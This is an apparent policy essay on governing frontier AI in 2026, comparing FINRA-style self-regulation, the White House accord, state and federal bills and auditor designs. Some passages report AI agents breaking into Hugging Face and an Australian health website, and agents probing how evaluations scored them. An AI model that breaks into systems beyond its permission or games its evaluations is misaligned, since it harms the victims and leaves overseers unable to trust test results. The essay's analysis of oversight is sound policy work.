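| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | 91 to 120 days from the earliest evaluation |
| OpenAI's agent and an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | At most 5 days |

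The table probably understates the usual delay, because it can include only incidents that somebody noticed.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to recognise its agents' part in it, and 46 days to publish a full report. Nine days is quick compared with the years that FINRA and the SEC spent on some fraud cases. But the attack lasted only three days, so OpenAI's first chance to correct anything came about a week after it ended, which was too late to limit that attack but could still help prevent another.

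The attack also raised doubts about how well evaluations measure safety. METR investigated it independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It seemed to METR that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to investigate their scoring. If agents try to find out how a test works, a good score is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

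Both companies changed course without an order from a regulator. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Both companies accepted delays to their own work, which is some evidence in favour of self-regulation. But the September incident showed that these pauses hadn't solved the problem. OpenAI then paused training more widely, and Reuters reported that the company had also shelved a new model planned for release in October.

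OpenAI's agents had also got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Australian government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review led by the prime minister's department. One was to consider a legal deadline for reporting cyber incidents caused by AI agents and cases in which a model does something its developer didn't intend.

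### A FINRA for AI

Also in July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body to test the most capable AI models before developers release them. He based the proposal on FINRA, which brokers fund and the SEC supervises. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as writing that the body's money would "likely mostly come from industry", because it would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

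The Trump administration considered giving such a body federal backing. A draft executive order failed to win enough support among officials, according to a report cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, attacked the idea in August. In remarks reproduced in *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said the "self" in self-regulation was a "total fig leaf" for government approval of new models. His objection to the label has some merit, because a private body that a public agency closely controls can work much like an agency. But that control is also the main reason American courts have let FINRA keep its powers.

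The companies then began planning a body of their own. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

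Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its standards. FINRA can expel a broker, who then can't legally stay in business, but an AI developer that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models.

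Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had the opposite worry to Sacks's. He accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and asked who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect.

The three companies do not appear to have launched the authority by 4 December, but their own target extends into 2027.

### Four layers of control

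On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fills one page. National Law Review summarises the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems.
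2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of both and makes sure that managers act on them.

The design is sensible within its limits. It provides a sensor, two checks on the sensor (much like Stafford Beer's audit channel), and a controller with authority over the company's managers. The accord also covers training as well as release, which matters because several of the incidents happened before the model's release.

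The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no penalties and puts no government agency in charge of compliance. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test, or what the board committee must do about a serious problem. Companies don't have to publish the audits, so outsiders may have to rely on a company's own statement that it passed.

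Each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Plants in Gujarat did the same before the experiment there, and their auditors missed most violations. AI auditors may do better because they have reputations to protect and many people are watching. But the accord includes none of the changes that made the Gujarat audits more truthful.

It may also be hard to find experts with no ties to the companies. In November a group of critics published a statement accusing Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes one of them, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, as saying that many safety organisations privately agreed but were afraid of losing funding or relationships if they signed. Hendrycks is not a neutral source, and nobody can check private conversations, but an auditor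 with the same fears would have a reason to soften a report.

| | FINRA | Planned standards authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Almost every broker that deals with the public | Nobody | Nobody |
| Public supervisor | SEC | None | None |
| Who checks | FINRA's own inspectors | Auditors it certifies | An auditor each company hires |
| Penalties | Fines, expulsion, lifetime bans | None announced | None |

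### Deadlines at the turn of the year

The accord had no timetable at first. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which would make the report due around 1 February 2027. The law firm adds that in June Trump had ordered a different voluntary arrangement, under which officials could examine frontier models before release. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

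On 3 December, members of the task force met the companies and agreed on the first deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to | Days since signing |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting in place controls that keep models out of other systems | 93 |
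| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 124 |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet and review compliance | 124 |

Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has announced a process by 31 December. A company can also easily name its auditor.

The order of the deadlines is odd, however. The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check, and the board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due. None of the published deadlines is for a completed audit, so a committee that meets on time may have no audit to read. The standards are also "internal", so one company could set a much lower minimum than another and both would have kept their promise.

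The accord's deadlines make it easier to judge than the White House commitments of 2023, which had none. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline will face embarrassment at most.

### Two more sets of promises

In November, some of the same companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the governments of Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain among its supporters, along with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of trouble and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese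 governments had not signed. It is unclear how anyone will enforce the declaration.

A shutdown promise is more specific than most of the accord. But it works only if the company knows something has gone wrong, and OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended.

On 4 December King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the drafters don't intend the principles to shape future regulation. One principle is that developers and the organisations that use their systems should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Demis Hassabis, the best-known backer, had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and said he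 would spend more time on policy.

### Rules with the force of law

The voluntary schemes exist alongside a growing number of laws. The European Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models. The US states of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) have their own laws on frontier AI.

Some of these laws limit how long developers can wait to report an incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from January 2027. Both deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so neither law would have shortened the nine days OpenAI took to recognise its own agents' attack. California's definition of an incident also centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that physically harms nobody may not count.

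Two California bills introduced in 2025 address questions that the accord leaves open. SB 813 proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Both would involve a public authority in the relationship between developers and the people who check them.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains a similar idea. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it on 23 July with five co-sponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. The companies that train the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. These organisations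 would have to judge whether a company's precautions were rigorous enough, which is harder than checking whether it has any.

OpenAI supports this requirement but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that already pays for outside audits loses little if its competitors must pay for them too. The large DNA suppliers reasoned the same way when they asked for compulsory screening.

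The most disputed question is what would happen to the state laws. The package of bills that produced the FRONTIER Act would place a three-year block, which Congress could renew, on state rules about how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that federal rules would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But on 19 November Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, published a revised version that Hashim and colleagues describe as setting a federal floor, which would normally allow states to be stricter. The revision also added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

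The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. In September it was still in committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, so a new version might well be closer to Trahan's.

States may move sooner. On 18 November California published a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that recommended placing independent monitors inside AI companies. It also recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns when a catastrophe is imminent. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, said he would start working with the legislature on these recommendations in January. The shutdown power would be the closest thing in American AI law to the NRC's power to close a reactor, the use of which finally changed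 the management at Peach Bottom.

Australia announced its plans on 10 November, together with the recommendations from the review of the health website incident. Frontier AI companies would have to do the following to operate there:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- tell the government about incidents rapidly
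- publish and maintain a safety framework
- adapt when the standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", helped by the technical staff of the Australian AI Safety Institute. This would be much stronger than the accord, but so far it is only an announcement, with no published draft law or start date. The government hasn't said which companies the law would cover, what "rapidly" means or how large the penalties would be.

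The government also hasn't settled how far officials could use a company's own incident report against it. A parliamentary committee recommended wider limits on such use to encourage early reporting, and the government has agreed to explore the idea. American aviation already protects pilots who report their own mistakes. For AI, the protection would have to be narrow enough that a company couldn't escape responsibility for a serious failure by reporting it first.

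### What Amodei asked Congress to require

In September, Amodei went further than the accord, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first of these proposals without waiting for other companies.

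*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out five principles for legislation. The table compares them with what Anthropic already does.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally | Publishes risk reports under its own policy |
| Testing and auditing | Independent tests, and government power to block an unsafe model | Uses outside testers, who can't block a release |
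| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each company with employee-like access | Has begun working with such evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors | A 14-day wait, with safety work exempt |
| Pacing | Safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further | Has delayed its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models |

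Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) outlines all five proposals. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, gives more detail on the first two. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly, and the government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it. These provisions would address two weaknesses of the accord, which lets companies keep their audits secret and gives no outsider the power to act.

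Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't think that obeying it should protect a company from negligence suits. His company was helping to plan a self-regulatory body, but the blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes his view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. In an invented example of the acceleration it is meant to slow, a model takes 120 days to build, and each model, once it is allowed to help, cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The next four models then take about 80, 53, 36 and 24 days.

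| Wait before each model may help | Time to build four successors |
|---|---|
| None | 193 days |
| 14 days | 249 days |
| 60 days | 433 days |
| 90 days | 553 days |

The calculation assumes that no work on the next model happens during the wait. In practice, people and older models would keep working, so the real slowdown would be smaller. The example still shows why a fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. A 60-day wait adds 75% to the 80 days needed for the first successor and 250% to the 24 days needed for the fourth. A fixed wait also keeps the time for human checks from shrinking as models get faster at building one another.

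Whether 14 days is long enough depends on how quickly people find hidden problems. OpenAI took nine days to recognise an attack that its victim had already announced. Anthropic disclosed its first break-ins at least 91 days after the earliest evaluation involved. If it learned of them only shortly before disclosing them, a similar problem could stay hidden for longer than even the 90-day wait.

### What Anthropic did unasked

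Anthropic has delayed the main training run for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of the essay, reports that the company wants to use the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

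This is better evidence of restraint than the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, because the company has given up something of value. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also just gone public, in November, at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so it now has outside shareholders who may object to lost revenue.

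Not all of Anthropic's competitors have followed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the same Freedom Bunker article. If customers move to Google while Anthropic waits, Google will be free riding on Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic could also gain from the delay if customers and recruits value caution. Amodei believes such effects are strong. He says other companies take much more interest in one of Anthropic's practices after a few job candidates cite it as their reason for turning those companies down.

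The embedded evaluators may have less access than he promised. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting them in, but concludes that neither has shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Unlike most of the utilities that founded INPO, AI developers compete directly for customers, so they have much more reason to keep their methods secret.

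Critics want Anthropic and the government to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Some Anthropic staff have asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors continue, according to a *New York Times* article by Jasmine Sun that Hashim and colleagues quote. Amodei rejected the suggestion, telling them the company could pace itself without "shooting itself in the foot". In January he and his colleagues will decide for themselves whether the next model is safe enough to train.

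## Arguments for and against industry-led AI standards

The most common argument for letting AI developers write safety standards is that they understand their models better than officials do. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building frontier models. Democratic Representative Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never oversee medicine, energy or aircraft. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech Bros 'Regulate Themselves'* reports both remarks.

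Johnson is right that regulators know less than developers. Thomas, who proposed a FINRA for AI in April, points out that a regulator would need details of training data, training methods and safety tests. Companies keep much of this secret, and some of it exists only as their staff's know-how. That is a good reason to have developers help design the tests and hand over the results, but not to let them decide whether they have passed. The FAA delegated approvals to Boeing because Boeing had the expertise, and then learned too little about MCAS.

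### Speed and pay

Private rules can also change faster than laws. FINRA, for example, can make minor rule changes immediately. Thomas notes that an AI safety framework written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4.

An article for the Cato Institute gives the best reply. The more power a private body has over companies, the more public supervision the Constitution requires, and the approvals and appeals bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The article suggests updating technical tests continuously and reserving the slower procedures for major decisions, such as blocking a model. This would preserve much of the speed where it matters most.

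But an industry body may not want to move quickly. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, admits that such a body would serve its members best by writing the minimum set of rules and then stopping. He would let a public agency demand a rule from the body by a deadline and write one itself if the response was inadequate.

Industry fees could also pay for specialists whom the government can't afford. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. Three hundred such engineers would cost $300 million a year, less than a quarter of FINRA's budget. Congress could let an ordinary agency charge fees and pay the same wages, but Thomas says it never has.

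In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) argues that an outside evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the developer's employees working alongside them will eventually apply to join the developer. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Higher pay would reduce that temptation, but if it comes from the developers or their investors, the evaluator still depends on them. Thomas would instead charge the companies that supply computing power, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold much of the money.

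### Rules while Congress waits

Voluntary standards may also be better than nothing while Congress fails to act. MacCleery (2026) reports in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* that in March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress create no new regulator and rely on "industry-led standards". Londono (2026) writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House are in many ways a positive step but leave questions open.

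Without settled rules, officials have improvised. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider such regulation less transparent and less stable than a statute. With published industry standards, companies would at least know what to expect.

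Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, points out in *Slippery slop* that the laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices already apply to AI companies. Judges have let several lawsuits against these companies proceed past the first stage.

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe if the damage would exceed what it could pay. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $4 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a quarter. Courts also act after the harm is done. So although existing law weakens the case for accepting whatever voluntary scheme is on offer, rules that apply before a model is used are still needed.

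### Could the FTC enforce a promise?

A public promise may have more legal force than a company intended. American law forbids deceptive business practices, so the FTC could sue a developer that told customers it tested every model for a particular danger but didn't. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in August that its AI cases focused on companies that promised more in their marketing than their products delivered, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

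Deception law lets the FTC act when a company lies about its safety work, but not when the work is inadequate. A company that openly weakens its framework before releasing a model hasn't deceived anyone about the new policy. Enforcement can also be slow. In 2012 the FTC ordered Facebook to keep its privacy promises, and in 2019 it fined the company $5 billion for breaking that order. Companies that expect to be sued over precise promises also have a reason to make vague ones.

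### Companies in a race

Opponents of voluntary standards argue that companies will abandon them under competitive pressure. Thomas cites Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause and says OpenAI shortened its safety testing. Anthropic also decided not to give Britain's AI Security Institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls a first for a major model. The institute could do nothing about it because companies take part voluntarily.

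Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. They do have some incentive, but each company mainly considers its own losses from an accident, as the ten firms did in the earlier example.

A contract might hold companies to their promises without a new law. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Competitors have the necessary skills and, unlike a paid auditor, a reason to look for faults. But they may go easy on each other to avoid retaliation. When America's largest accounting firms reviewed one another, none ever failed a review. The proposed agreement would also cover only models already on sale, whereas several of this year's break-ins involved unreleased models.

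### Who pays the auditor

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. The experiment in Gujarat is the best evidence for this objection, and the White House accord lets each company choose its auditor. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, adds that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Even an honest auditor can miss a danger that falls outside that scope.

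Amodei defends embedded evaluators by pointing out that some banks have public supervisors working alongside their staff. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it. He thinks the AI arrangement would be closer to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. That comparison may be too harsh, since Andersen earned large fees from Enron and a non-profit evaluator need not take any money from the developer. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access, which the company can withdraw.

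In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy propose letting AI companies fund shared testing equipment but using only outside money to pay the people who define "safe" and "tested". They warn against repeating the example of credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the sellers of the bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

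### Whether private rules prevent public ones

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of AI regulation but says it should not be all of it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. His colleague Elizabeth Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

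Khan gives the example of Meta, which began setting up bodies to oversee its own conduct around 2018. She thinks they served mainly to keep the government from intervening, and notes that jury trials later revealed Meta had concealed evidence of harm to children. Supporters of self-regulation also acknowledge this motive. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which favours self-regulation, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies adopt it partly "to stave off federal or state intervention".

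Voluntary standards can delay binding rules for years. The oil industry introduced a voluntary safety-management standard for offshore drilling in 1993, but it became compulsory only in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The law might have come late anyway, but the voluntary standard gave officials a reason to wait.

Private rules can also become the basis of law, as the boiler code did. The boiler makers wanted states to adopt common rules, while several oil companies opposed making parts of their industry's standards compulsory. So it matters whether an industry supports giving its standards legal force. AI developers' record on this is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI support compulsory audits. The companies planning the new standards authority first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan, but are now going ahead without it.

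Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, suggests a useful safeguard in the Washington Examiner. He would have any compulsory system of AI self-regulation expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it.

### Safety talks and antitrust law

When Amodei called for a slower pace of development, he asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could hold certain conversations about safety. On 15 September, Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He thought the companies were asking for barriers against new competitors. David Sacks made a similar accusation in October 2025, saying Anthropic was using fear to capture regulators at the expense of start-ups.

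The companies may not need an antitrust waiver. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for one just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. Antitrust experts pointed to an earlier official statement that companies may share cybersecurity information.

Whether antitrust law allows AI companies to cooperate on safety probably depends on what they agree to do. Warning a competitor about a security flaw is fairly safe legally, and courts usually weigh the benefits of a common technical standard against the harm to competition. An agreement to release fewer or weaker models is much riskier, because courts normally condemn agreements among competitors to limit output, whatever their benefits. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked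 for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The arguments for a narrow waiver don't justify an exemption that broad.

Thomas argues that compliance costs hardly matter to new competitors because frontier models already cost billions of dollars. That is true for the largest developers. But a hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million per model would add 1 percent to the cost of a $2 billion model and 20 percent to the cost of a $100 million one. Ferguson said in August that competitive models seemed to be getting cheaper to build. If so, Thomas's argument will become less convincing over time.

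A sensible threshold would reduce the problem. Thomas would start with models trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market exceed. He would also let the public supervisor change the threshold, because otherwise the existing members could set it to suit themselves.

### Developers outside the scheme

A standards body run by American companies has no direct control over a developer in China, or over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't reliably recall a model's weights after publishing them. Strict rules for members could also send customers to companies that haven't joined.

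Thomas proposes controlling access through the businesses that run and sell models in the United States. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model only after the regulator certified it. For open-weight models, the government would keep a register of versions that passed its tests, and a business using one would have to declare that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get an unapproved model, but expects the rules to cover most business use.

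This answers much of the commercial objection. It does less for safety, because someone who wants to make a weapon won't ask a cloud company for a certified model. It also requires a law, which a voluntary industry body can't pass.

Foreign companies would have to obey these rules without voting on them. Thomas thinks this is unavoidable because the most sensitive tests require American security clearances. The specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations warn that even allied governments may not trust an American body funded by American companies.

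### FINRA without the law behind it

A company that left the planned AI authority could stay in business, unlike a broker that leaves FINRA, so the authority could fine members only up to what they thought membership was worth.

An AI standards body would also lack a supervisor like the SEC, which would matter just as much. FINRA's predecessor had the data that showed dealers avoiding odd-eighth quotes, but did little until the SEC forced it to change. Without a supervisor, nobody could make an AI standards body investigate its largest members, and nobody could hear an appeal from a small company that the body had treated unfairly. Thomas adds that FINRA can coordinate competitors without breaking antitrust law because Congress put the arrangement in a statute. A private AI body would therefore have weaker powers than FINRA and more legal risk.

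Hoefer defends a voluntary start by pointing out that Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983. But FINRA's predecessor operated under SEC supervision from the beginning and could deny nonmembers the discounts that members gave one another. This history supports starting with voluntary membership much better than it supports starting without a supervisor.

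Even an AI body that copied FINRA faithfully would face new problems, because it might have only a dozen members. Thomas thinks this would make supervision easier, since a fraudster such as Madoff can hide among FINRA's thousands of firms. But each member would also have more influence, and officials might hesitate to shut down one of the few leading American developers.

Unlike a FINRA inspection, an AI evaluation could also produce dangerous findings, such as instructions for attacking a power grid. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect a body with access to every developer's unreleased models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

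### How closely AI resembles nuclear power

In their Oxford paper, Simpson and colleagues draw four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary schemes can be useful because AI companies have the necessary expertise and money, but two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators. Aviation and nuclear power both improved while a public agency could ground aircraft or close reactors.

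The similarity between AI and nuclear power varies with the feature one compares.

| | American reactor owners after 1979 | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | An accident could close other owners' plants, and all owners had to help pay for it | A shared reputation, but no shared bill |
| Common technology | Similar reactors, with few secrets between local monopolies | Similar methods, with many secrets between competitors |
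| Known failure modes | Engineers knew many of the ways a core could overheat | Researchers disagree about how to measure several dangers |
| Insurance | Compulsory, and linked to INPO's evaluations | Not compulsory |
| Public backstop | The NRC could close a plant | No American agency has a standing power to block a model |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares the threat to AI companies with the Three Mile Island accident, because a rare disaster at one company could turn an already pessimistic public against all of them. So far the companies' fates don't look so closely tied. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion only four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, since the attack injured nobody and the public might react very differently to a deadly accident. Reactor owners, by contrast, had already experienced a disaster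 when they founded INPO.

AI companies use similar technology, which should help them learn from one another's mistakes. They could share warnings without revealing everything about how they train their models, much as NASA removes identifying details from pilots' reports. But full inspections by competitors would be harder to arrange than they were among utilities.

The largest technical difference is in measurement. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that AI changes so quickly that an audit before release is a "moving target", and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. INPO could ask a plant to reduce unplanned shutdowns. AI developers don't yet have an equally accepted warning sign, though counting how often agents get past their controls would be a start.

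Insurers could help with basic precautions. Thomas notes that cyber insurers eventually reduced their customers' losses, largely by getting them to install software updates promptly and use stronger login checks. This took decades, even though these were established practices that insurers could easily verify. Judging whether a new AI model might deceive its testers would be much harder for them. Insurers also can't cover every disaster. Even for nuclear accidents, Thomas says, the private insurers' pool offers policies of only $500 million.

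The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a good model for sharing warnings among AI developers, but not for controlling a developer that ignores them. INPO got its strongest results at Peach Bottom after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had closed the plant, and an AI version would have no such agency to support it.

### Three ways to combine private and public control

Most of the serious proposals give companies or private experts some of the work and keep a public authority in the feedback loop.

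| Design | Sensor | Controller | Means of action | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised SRO | The SRO's examiners | The SRO's board, under a public agency | Extra tests, fines or suspension of a model | Members influence the board, or appeals take too long |
| Licensed verifiers | Private organisations that test developers | The verifiers, under an agency that licenses them | Refusing approval, or revoking a verifier's licence | Developers choose the most lenient verifier |
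| Government-run testing | A public laboratory | A public agency | Delaying, restricting or withdrawing a model | The agency lacks experts, access or political independence |

Under Thomas's supervised SRO, a model that scored above a set limit on a test of biological risk would need further tests before release. If the results were bad, the developer would have to improve its safeguards or keep the model off the market. The SRO could suspend a model released without approval, and the public agency could act if the SRO didn't. The tests would also cover models that a company used only internally, which is important after this year's break-ins.

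The CEPA think tank points to a precedent in the electricity industry. After blackouts across the northeastern United States in 2003, Congress let an existing industry association write and enforce compulsory reliability standards under a federal commission. The three AI companies could place their planned authority under public supervision in the same way.

The self-regulatory organization's board would probably be a weak point. Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members by two or three, and would require each new independent member to win majority support from both groups. This would keep out people the industry doesn't respect, but it would also let the industry block anyone it considered too strict. A public agency could reject bad candidates but couldn't easily seat a good one whom the industry had blocked.

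Testing by licensed verifiers would be more clearly separate from the companies. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. Hadfield was at OpenAI and Clark at Anthropic when they wrote it, but they argued that relying too much on self-regulation makes companies less accountable to the public.

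Thomas objects that the government would have to repeat the verifiers' tests to know whether they were any good, but it would need to repeat only some of them. False reports fell sharply in Gujarat under a reform in which engineers checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. The government could also assign verifiers by lottery, so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one. California's SB 813 would license verifiers but leave participation voluntary, so a developer in a hurry could stay out.

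The Cato Institute's article favours several specialist bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. One for biological risks might answer to the health department and another to the federal cybersecurity agency. A single technical centre would set minimum standards for all of them. Specialists might notice dangers that a general regulator would miss, but a risk that combined biology and hacking could end up outside both bodies' remits.

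Government-run testing gives companies the least control. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would enforce safety testing and deal with competition and data protection. Public officials can more easily handle classified information. A law could also guarantee them access to a model before release, and Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 shows why that matters.

An agency would still need skilled staff and the will to use its powers. The SEC had authority over Madoff but never checked his trades. Thomas notes that American agencies also face more political pressure now that presidents can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He expects any public supervisor to follow the party in power, so he relies on the SRO's board for independence. But a board can't replace a supervisor that refuses to act against a dangerous model.

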